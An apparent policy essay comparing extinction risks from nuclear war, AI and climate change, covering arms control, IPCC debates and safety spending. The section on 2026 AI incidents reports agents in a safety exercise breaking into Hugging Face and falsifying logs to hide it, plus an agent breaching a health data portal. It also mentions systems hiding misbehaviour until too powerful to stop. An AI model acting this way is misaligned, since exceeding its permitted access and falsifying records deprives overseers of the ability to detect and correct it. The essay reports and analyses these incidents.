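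At the launch, the committee also asked researchers to study the full range of outcomes instead of concentrating on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible for planning, but a comparison of hazards has to include the extreme case. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the civilian scientists are right about a war that starves 5 billion people, the expected deaths if that war happens would be 500 million.

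Another official assessment is due in 2027. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, including those on climate, health and farming, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Japan Times reports that the 21 experts chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, as one of two deputy chairs. At the panel's first meeting, Tomonaga said he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". That claim is much stronger than the existing famine estimates support.

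### Why billions of deaths need not mean extinction

Even in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, well over a billion people would still have food. Australia does unusually well in their model because it grows a lot of wheat and its climate stays warm enough for the crop. They add that refugees would probably head there, which could make the real outcome worse.

The smoke would also clear within years, although the oceans might stay colder for decades. If war and famine killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, roughly the population of Germany. They would be scattered over several continents, and extinction would require something else, such as disease or a long failure to grow food, to kill every remaining group. Forecasters can therefore think a nuclear catastrophe is fairly likely but that extinction from one is very unlikely.

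The main reason to rank AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk is the disputed claim that AI could pursue survivors, which soot and radiation cannot do. The case for nuclear famine requires far fewer assumptions, since the warheads exist and we know that cities burn. People who rank hazards by deaths among those now alive therefore have a good case for putting nuclear war first, at least for the next few years. The case for putting AI first is stronger for people who care most about extinction.

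### Estimating the chance of a war that has not happened

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in the command bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real.

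Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though it could not yet have detected them. He was right, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported the warning as real, his commanders might have had the same doubts or waited for the radar. The incident could therefore be evidence that the world survived because of one man's good judgement, or that the system had enough checks to catch a mistake. We can't estimate the probability that it would have led to war because we don't know what the commanders would have done.

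The long peace between nuclear powers does not settle the matter either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so for 77 years two rival states have been able to attack each other with nuclear weapons. If the risk of nuclear war had been the same every year, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would be:

| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years |
|---|---|
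| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The record of 77 years without nuclear war makes a yearly risk of 10% very hard to believe. But such a record was only twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who began by thinking both equally plausible has little reason to choose between them now, even though nuclear war over another 77 years would be about seven times as likely at 1% as at 0.1%.

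Near misses have been more common than nuclear wars, but using them to estimate the risk requires guessing how likely each was to end in war. Suppose there were ten serious ones in the 77 years. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in war, the yearly risk was about 0.65%, but if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it was only 0.013%. Nobody knows which is closer, and some incidents may still be secret. Estimates of nuclear risk therefore also depend on judgement, so it overstates the difference to say that nuclear war has real data and AI has none.

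### What the AI incidents of 2026 show

AI has also had some near misses. In 2026, almost 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were running on OpenAI models in a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

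These incidents are good evidence that AI can do serious harm without a person directing it to. The agents attacked real computers outside their exercise, in large numbers, and covered their tracks. People who worry about loss of control had long predicted behaviour like this, and sceptics could once reply that it happened only in contrived tests.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Breaking into a website is much easier than defeating every human attempt to stop a system. The falsified logs show some skill at concealment, but VOA's account gives no sign of the other abilities that the RAND team thought an AI would need to kill everyone. A forecaster who put the risk at 10% and one who put it at 0.01% could both have expected break-ins of this kind, so neither has to change their estimate much.

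In 1983 Stanislav Petrov stopped a Soviet warning system's false alarm from spreading, whereas in 2026 the machines acted before people did. But researchers can study AI failures far more easily than nuclear crises, which can't be rerun. They can run an agent thousands of times under slightly different conditions and measure how often it breaks the rules. If companies share what they find, the evidence about AI accidents could improve much faster than the evidence about nuclear war has.

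### Is there a second chance?

After a single nuclear explosion, leaders could still stop the war. They might not, because a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and each side might fear losing its own missiles if it waited. Nobody knows how to remove soot from the stratosphere, but the famine it would cause would take months or years to develop, giving surviving governments some time to ration food and plant different crops.

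For AI, the answer depends on how a disaster would begin. If systems become dangerous gradually, accidents should get worse step by step, and governments could tighten the rules after each one, as they have done with aircraft. The 2026 incidents would then be useful early warnings. If a system instead behaved well until it was too powerful to stop, the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover, so people would have to take precautions before using the system. Falsified logs are worrying because they hide failures that people could otherwise learn from.

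The argument for acting early on AI is therefore strongest for people who expect a sudden loss of control. Those who expect gradual trouble may reasonably put more effort into reporting and investigating accidents. For nuclear war, much of the benefit has to come from preventing the first explosion or stopping escalation soon after, though better food planning would still save lives if both failed.

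### States, companies and civilian benefits

Nine states own all the world's nuclear weapons, while private companies build many of the most advanced AI systems. This could make AI easier to control, because a government can force a company to stop, but no higher authority can force the United States or Russia to disarm. It could also make an international agreement harder to carry out, since the governments that sign it would first have to control their own companies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that China and the United States would both need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before either country could reliably warn the other.

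The benefits differ too. A country that dismantles a warhead loses no medicines and no income, although supporters of deterrence would say that it loses some protection. AI has many civilian uses, and the same general-purpose system can often do both helpful and harmful work. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" while saying that people have to watch it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

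These benefits don't make an AI catastrophe less likely, but they mean that preventing one requires giving up more. A ban on all advanced AI would sacrifice many of them, so it would need a stronger justification than a rule that applied only to the most dangerous systems or uses. A government might therefore rank AI as the larger risk and still find that it would give up less by reducing the danger from nuclear weapons first.

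### Arms control as a model for AI

American and Soviet leaders agreed to limit weapons that each side could count. Missile silos and bombers are large enough to see from space, and inspectors can check them on the ground. New START, the last treaty in a series that began in 1972, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

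Efforts to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons rely on the fact that every weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting these materials from civilian reactors and laboratories.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Many supporters of the idea want inspectors to track computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that this is more practical than tracking data or algorithms. Advanced chips are physical objects, so people can count them or refuse to sell them, and only a few companies can make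 them. The largest models also need huge data centres, whose buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use are hard to hide.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for on-site inspections. A warhead has one purpose, but the same chips can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to check the computations as well as the hardware, without exposing a company's secrets.

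The people using the chips may also be in another country. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power abroad without buying the restricted chips. A count of the chips inside China would have missed this rented computing power.

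A finished AI model is harder still to track, because it is a file. Stealing plutonium leaves the stockpile short by that amount, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, so a limit that catches every dangerous project today may miss some in a few years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes much more slowly.

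Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce and would leave the world relying on those few. They would rather strengthen defences, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. This seems right for abilities that will soon run on cheap hardware. It is less convincing for the largest systems if those are the most likely to escape control, since good defences might not be enough against them. Chip inspections look most useful for finding the few projects large enough to build such systems, while building them still takes a huge data centre.

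The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. An AI treaty that relied on promises alone could fail in the same way, because data centres, like laboratories, can use the same equipment for peaceful and dangerous purposes.

### Where the talks stand

The nuclear arms control model has itself weakened. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal limits for the first time in more than half a century. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

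The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both countries saw the need for quick talks. Six months later there was no dialogue, according to a source cited in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000, so it refuses to join and wants them to make large cuts first, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

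On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limiting it. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that by mid-November, US officials had not said whether the channel was working.

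The hotline comparison is fair, because communication can help even when neither side will accept a limit. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed their first limits on missiles nine years later. If AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure from an American data centre, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could convince the other that such a breach was not deliberate. An investor in the same article says the two governments still have to define an "incident" and decide who will answer the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

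After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this, and neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance. Satellites would help little, because images of a missile don't show whether an officer or a program approves its launch.

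## How does AI risk compare with climate risk?

Warming is already killing people, and scientists have measured what causes it, whereas an AI takeover has never happened and researchers disagree about whether one is possible. Yet Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change, the same as from nuclear war. Someone can therefore consistently consider climate change the worse problem today and AI the greater threat to human survival.

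### Cause, pace and control

Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mostly on the total emitted so far. The UN Environment Programme estimates that every five years of emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming (*UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, Mail & Guardian, 2026), so each year of delay in cutting emissions adds about 0.02°C. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because we don't know how much risk another year of development adds.

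Climate change can have abrupt stages too. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes some of them. In one model, about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and cooling the planet back to today's temperature does not restore it. The ice would still melt slowly, whereas in the most feared AI scenarios people might have only days or months to react.

Warming is also causing visible damage now. The *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) from Climate Action Tracker, which monitors governments' climate policies, lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among the effects of warming. The AI break-ins of 2026 did real harm, but on a much smaller scale.

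Billions of people cause emissions, while only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, and governments can regulate those companies. But one participant breaking the rules matters much less for the climate than for AI. Climate Action Tracker estimates that leaving out all the targets of the United States raises projected warming in 2100 by less than 0.1°C, even though the country is one of the largest emitters. If the people most worried about AI are right, a single developer that ignored the rules could cause the whole catastrophe. An AI agreement would therefore need fewer participants than a climate agreement, but much stricter compliance.

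The time left to act on climate change depends partly on how much warming one hopes to prevent. Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to pass 1.5°C, the limit governments hoped to keep to under the Paris Agreement, around 2030. Cutting emissions after that would still prevent harm, but it gets harder. Keeping the overshoot as small as is still possible would require cuts of about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year after 2035. For AI, the time left could be a few years or several centuries, depending on which forecasters one believes.

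### The case for climate change as an existential risk

Kemp and colleagues argue that climate change could cause a global catastrophe and that scientists have hardly studied how. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They don't claim that climate change will probably end humanity. They call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme".

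"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, gives four reasons for concern about catastrophic climate change. Climate change played a role in the fall of several past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could put so many systems under stress at once that they fail together, as banks did in 2008. And it could leave people unable to recover from a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

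Food shows how the third of these might happen. In one study that Kemp and colleagues cite, four regions grow most of the maize. The annual chance of production losses above 10% is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Countries can usually make up for one bad harvest by importing food, but that becomes much harder if the main exporters all have bad harvests at the same time.

The heavy tail of possible warming adds to the concern. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best estimate is 3°C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C.

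The historical argument seems the weakest of the four, because past societies could not ship grain across oceans as modern ones can. Kemp and colleagues themselves urge care in drawing lessons from those societies. They have better evidence that researchers neglect catastrophic climate outcomes. Only 9% of the 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review had a section on extreme effects or on risks such as famine and conflict. None of the 14 special reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had dealt with catastrophic warming.

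### Neglected or overused?

Two months later, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists already gave extreme scenarios too much attention. Roughly half of the references to emissions scenarios in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts were to the most extreme one, RCP8.5 or its later version SSP5-8.5, which assumes a huge expansion of fossil fuel use. Burgess and colleagues thought a middle scenario, with 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, was a more plausible upper end.

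In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues conceded that the highest emissions looked unlikely. They did not accept that the temperatures projected from those emissions were also unlikely, since the climate might respond more strongly than expected. They also pointed out that studying a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying catastrophe. Both sides can be right, because researchers ran RCP8.5 through thousands of models of crops and floods without asking whether societies would collapse.

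Events have since supported the critics on emissions. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reports that in April 2026, the scientists who design scenarios for the next IPCC assessment wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives three reasons: recent emissions have followed the middle path, renewable energy has become much cheaper, and governments have adopted some climate policies. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

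The new top scenario has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5, according to Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026). IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the modellers' own explainer, states that warming in this scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain.

The table gives central estimates of warming by 2100 from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), its 2026 successor and Climate Action Tracker.

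| Assumption | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Governments meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet their long-term targets | – | 2.1°C | 1.9–2.1°C |

UNEP's pledge estimate rose between its two reports partly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. All the central estimates are slightly below the 3°C that Kemp and colleagues call extreme. Climate Action Tracker gives a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C for current policies, and warming would continue after 2100.

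The lower emissions may postpone some dangers without removing them. Kemp and colleagues estimated that by 2070 about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. They used a scenario with fast population growth and 2.8°C of warming by about 2070. Pielke says the scientists have now retired that scenario too, but current policies would still bring the same warming by 2100.

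Kemp and colleagues also tried to show how easily small risks add up. They listed five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

This assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five layers had to fail, and the failures were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion. The actual probability must lie between these two estimates, since severe warming would also make harvests and governments more likely to fail. It depends heavily on the links between the layers, which researchers know least about.

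Critics also worry about the effects of frightening people with research on catastrophic climate change. Burgess and colleagues note that exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support the research but fear that it could make the problem look unsolvable. Kemp and colleagues answer that studies of nuclear winter encouraged disarmament rather than dictatorship. These examples show that fear can lead to good or bad policies, which is a reason to watch how politicians use the research rather than to avoid doing it.

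### Why warming is more likely to worsen other risks

Three of the four reasons Kemp and colleagues give for concern about climate catastrophe involve harm from something other than heat, such as war, disease, economic breakdown or a failed recovery. Warming could cause extinction by itself only if it made every part of the planet uninhabitable, which Vermeer's team at RAND did not expect from ordinary climate change. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the IPCC's newer "likely" range for climate sensitivity, 2.5°C to 4°C, also made the hottest outcomes look less probable, though feedbacks remain uncertain.

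Economic projections also describe an outcome far from extinction. Burgess and colleagues cite estimates that the middle scenario would reduce the world's output in 2100 by about 2% to 15%, while income per person more than doubles in most countries even under pessimistic assumptions about growth. If income doubled and climate damage then took 15% of it, people would still be 70% richer than today. But such models mostly leave out wars and cascading failures, so they cannot rule out the route that most worries Kemp and colleagues.

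Suppose that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1%, and that climate-driven disputes over water and migration raise it to 1.1%. Over 77 years, the chance of a nuclear war would rise from 54% to 57%. That increase could mean millions of expected deaths, but a list of separate hazards would count those deaths under nuclear war. Climate change may therefore deserve to rank higher than its own extinction estimate suggests.

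Like climate change, AI can worsen other risks. Some researchers also describe a direct route to extinction in which the AI works around people's defences, whereas climate hazards can overwhelm defences such as sea walls but do not adapt to them.

### How experts form agreement

Hundreds of scientists assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Other experts and governments comment on their drafts, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. The scientists rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. They express probabilities in set terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. An official can then tell whether an estimate of a small risk is well supported.

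Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Kemp and colleagues think the need for consensus also adds to scientists' habit of avoiding drama. However, the IPCC's heavy use of RCP8.5 suggests that cautiously worded reports can still rely on extreme modelling assumptions.

The IPCC's procedure is slow, and governments can delay it. The IPCC completed its last two assessments in 2014 and 2023, and countries are in a standoff over the timing of the next, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post*. If an AI panel had reported in 2018 and followed the same nine-year gap, its next report would not come until 2027, long after ChatGPT's release.

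The closest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, comes out much more often. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, about a year after the first. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel that included nominees from some 30 countries. Governments do not negotiate the text, and the report recommends no particular policies. This makes it quicker to produce and more independent, but governments can ignore it more easily because their delegates did not approve the wording.

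Experts agree less about AI risk than about climate risk. Climate scientists have a shared physical theory and more than a century of temperature measurements. The *International AI Safety Report* describes wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is, so it cannot report an agreed probability.

Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 while scientists still disagreed about how much the planet would warm. The accepted range for the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, but scientists already agreed that carbon dioxide warms the planet. AI researchers disagree about a more basic question, whether anyone will build a system that could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. Their disagreement weakens the case for very expensive measures more than the case for cheap ones, such as testing systems and reporting accidents,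 which would also help settle the dispute.

### People who put other problems first

Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The 342 who disagreed explained why in their own words, and researchers sorted each answer into one or more themes.

The most common objection, raised by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more, and many of these people named climate change. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Of the younger half, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half. The researchers had not planned this comparison and want a larger study to confirm it.

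The 36% are a share of those who disagreed, so they are only about 11% of everyone surveyed. The sample was also not representative of the country, and people may not know their real reasons for an opinion. The statement invited a comparison by naming pandemics and nuclear war, and someone could reject that comparison and still want AI companies to follow safety rules.

The case for dealing with climate change before AI seems reasonable if politicians can handle only a few large problems at a time. Warming hurts people now, and we know that cutting emissions would help. AI may never cause extinction, and nobody is sure which measures would prevent it.

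One reply is that an unlikely harm can deserve action if it is large enough. Suppose a flood defence would certainly save 10,000 lives, and an AI rule would reduce the chance of everyone dying by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives on average. If each costs less than other ways of saving as many lives, a government should adopt both. If they cost the same and it can afford only one, the flood defence is slightly better. Its benefit is also more certain, because engineers can check their estimate, while the AI estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

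This reply is more convincing about money than about attention. Governments can borrow to pay for a second programme, but they can't give legislators more hours in the day. The objectors are therefore right to ask what attention to AI risk would displace, but they still need evidence that it would displace climate policy in particular.

### Lessons from climate politics

People who want early action on AI often point to the harm caused by delay on climate. UNEP says decades of insufficient action have ended any realistic chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. Returning to that level by 2100 would now require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to about eight years of emissions. Mail & Guardian reports that UNEP doubts this is possible.

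The lesson from climate policy applies only partly to AI. Carbon dioxide behaves as it did in 1992, so a carbon tax designed then would still make sense, but a detailed AI rule from 2018 would probably have targeted the wrong systems. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to set up lasting institutions early, such as inspectorates and accident reporting systems, than to write detailed technical rules.

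Climate politics also shows how an industry can organise doubt. In 1989, oil, coal and car companies helped to found the Global Climate Coalition, which spent the next decade stressing uncertainties in climate science and opposing limits on emissions. AI companies also have a financial interest in light regulation. But several of their chief executives signed the statement warning of extinction from AI, whereas oil executives did not campaign to warn the public about warming. Some critics suspect that the AI executives' warnings are marketing, and a company can support a general warning while fighting a specific law. There is also much more honest disagreement about AI than there was about the cause of warming, so it would be unfair to treat every sceptic as a lobbyist.

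Investment can also lock in a danger. A coal plant can run for 40 years, and its owners lose money if it closes early. Climate Action Tracker attributes the continued growth in emissions to new fossil fuel infrastructure and rising energy demand. Data centres are also expensive, but they can run safer software on the same chips, and those chips go out of date within years. AI lock-in seems more likely to come from users, because once hospitals, banks and armies depend on a system, switching it off could itself be dangerous.

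Warnings can also lose credibility when scientists revise them. After scientists retired the RCP8.5 emissions scenario, President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the change to attack climate regulation in its paper *RCP8.5*. The scenario was never a forecast, and it became implausible partly because solar power got cheaper and governments acted. AI researchers could face the same complaint if precautions work, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen. They can limit the damage by saying in advance what each scenario assumes and what evidence would make them drop it.

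Cheap alternatives to fossil fuels have probably done more for the climate than fear of the worst case. Clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker, and customers got the same electricity as before. AI has no comparable alternative yet. If researchers found a way to make AI systems controllable without making them slower or less useful, most companies would have little reason to refuse it. But one company that did refuse could still do far more harm than one coal plant.

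## Does spending match the size of the risks?

The world invests about $2 trillion a year in limiting climate change and adapting to it. Philanthropists gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025, and foundations gave $27 million to work on nuclear issues in 2021. Spending therefore doesn't match the priorities of the American public, which ranks nuclear war first among causes of extinction, or of the specialists who rank AI first. But these totals count very different things, and a small budget can be right if more money would achieve little.

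### What the money adds up to

The climate figures in the table come from *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). The AI figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by Manifund, a grant-making platform. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the pandemic figure. The figure for nuclear philanthropy comes from a database of foundation grants, as quoted in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The figures for two US government programmes are approximate and come from federal budgets of the mid-2020s.

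| Hazard | Amount per year | Year | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $2.06 trillion | 2025, preliminary | Public and private investment worldwide | Abraham and colleagues |
| Climate change, adaptation only | $64 billion | 2024 | Preparing for the effects of warming | Abraham and colleagues |
| Pandemics | $17.6 billion | 2023 budget | A US request for $88.2 billion over five years | Shulman and Thornley |
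| Nuclear war, government | About $2.5 billion | Mid-2020s | US non-proliferation programmes | US federal budget |
| Nuclear war, philanthropy | $27 million | 2021 | Foundation grants | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
| AI, philanthropy | About $570 million | 2025 | Grants by the main funders, with some overlap | Manifund |
| AI, government institutes | Over £27 million in total | 2026 | A research fund of the UK AI Security Institute and its partners | Manifund |
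| Asteroids | A few hundred million dollars | Mid-2020s | NASA's planetary defence work | US federal budget |

Most climate finance is not a payment for safety. Abraham and colleagues count the whole cost of any investment that helps the climate. If a family pays $40,000 for an electric car instead of $35,000 for a petrol one, all $40,000 goes into the total, even though the family needed a car anyway. Households spent $332 billion in 2024 on electric cars, heat pumps, solar panels and similar goods. Countries would need new power stations even if the planet were not warming, and solar is now often the cheapest kind. Private investors supplied 66% of climate finance in 2024, and the Policy Center for the New South's *The New Architects of Climate Action* (2026) describes them as driven by returns.

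Narrower counts of climate finance are much smaller. Down To Earth reports that developed countries provided or mobilised $136.7 billion for developing ones in 2024, by the OECD's count. Even $2 trillion may be too little, though it is by far the largest budget for any of these hazards. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world will need at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, three times the 2025 total. Growth in spending slowed to about 2.5% in 2025.

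The pandemic figure is what the Biden administration requested in one budget rather than actual spending, and it excludes every other country. The nuclear figures depend on what one thinks prevents war. Someone who believes that deterrence keeps the peace could add the cost of the arsenals, which is tens of billions of dollars, while someone who thinks the arsenals are the danger would subtract it.

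The AI total is the sum of 2025 grants from the funders that Manifund lists. It counts some money twice, because these funders also give to one another, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $409 million of the total, though part of that went through a fund for catastrophic risks more generally. The same list totals about $1.85 billion for 2026, but this includes $1 billion that Coefficient has set aside for all catastrophic risks and an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

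Donors who worry about human extinction tend to follow the specialists' ranking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. But a field that gets most of its money from one donor can lose that money quickly.

### How nuclear work lost its largest funder

Foundation grants for nuclear issues fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, had funded the field for four decades and gave it around $20 million a year from 2015. At the end of 2020, the foundation decided to leave the field. The foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* describes a final $30 million to ease the exit, and the programme closed in 2023.

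In 2015, MacArthur set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw good evidence of its grantees' work but "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. MacArthur left for that reason, not because it thought nuclear war had become unlikely. A funder with a more modest aim, such as making false alarms less dangerous, might have stayed despite the same evidence.

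Russia invaded Ukraine and public fear of nuclear war rose while MacArthur was winding down its grants. Toma (2022) estimated that June that MacArthur's exit left a gap of about $5 million a year, after counting new funders such as Longview Philanthropy, but added that filling it would not be enough because the field was already highly neglected.

### Why a small budget does not prove neglect

Asteroid searches have cost little by government standards, yet astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids. Spending another billion dollars could reduce only the small risk that remains. Spending almost nothing on prevention may also be sensible for supervolcanoes, because nobody can stop them from erupting, though stored food could still help survivors.

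Some of the strongest measures add little to a budget. A treaty that limits missiles costs far less than the missiles. A law that requires AI companies to test their systems puts most of the cost on the companies, and none of the totals above would include that cost.

In 2002 the economists Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting its data, and should often spend much less. A company with a 10% chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $10 million, so it should spend at most about $3.7 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. Gordon and Loeb's assumptions may not hold for nuclear war or AI, but the reasoning behind the limit applies widely, because a budget should depend on how much risk the money can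 remove as well as on how much risk there is.

Suppose hazard A kills 10,000 people a year on average and hazard B kills 1,000. A government has $300 million to divide between them. The table shows how many lives each additional $100 million would save.

| Spending | Lives saved from hazard A | Lives saved from hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 400 | 300 |
| Second $100 million | 200 | 60 |
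| Third $100 million | 100 | 10 |

The best plan spends $200 million on hazard A and $100 million on hazard B, which saves 900 lives. Spending all $300 million on A would save 700. A should therefore get twice as much money as B, even though it is ten times as deadly.

As a general rule, money is well divided among hazards when the next dollar would prevent the same expected loss wherever it was spent. If it would prevent more in one place, moving a dollar there would help. Some hazards may rightly get nothing, because even the first dollar spent on them would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere. To show that a hazard is neglected, we therefore need to know what the next dollar spent on it would do, and we can't learn that from the totals in the spending table.

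### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, often estimate the value of the next dollar by multiplying three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

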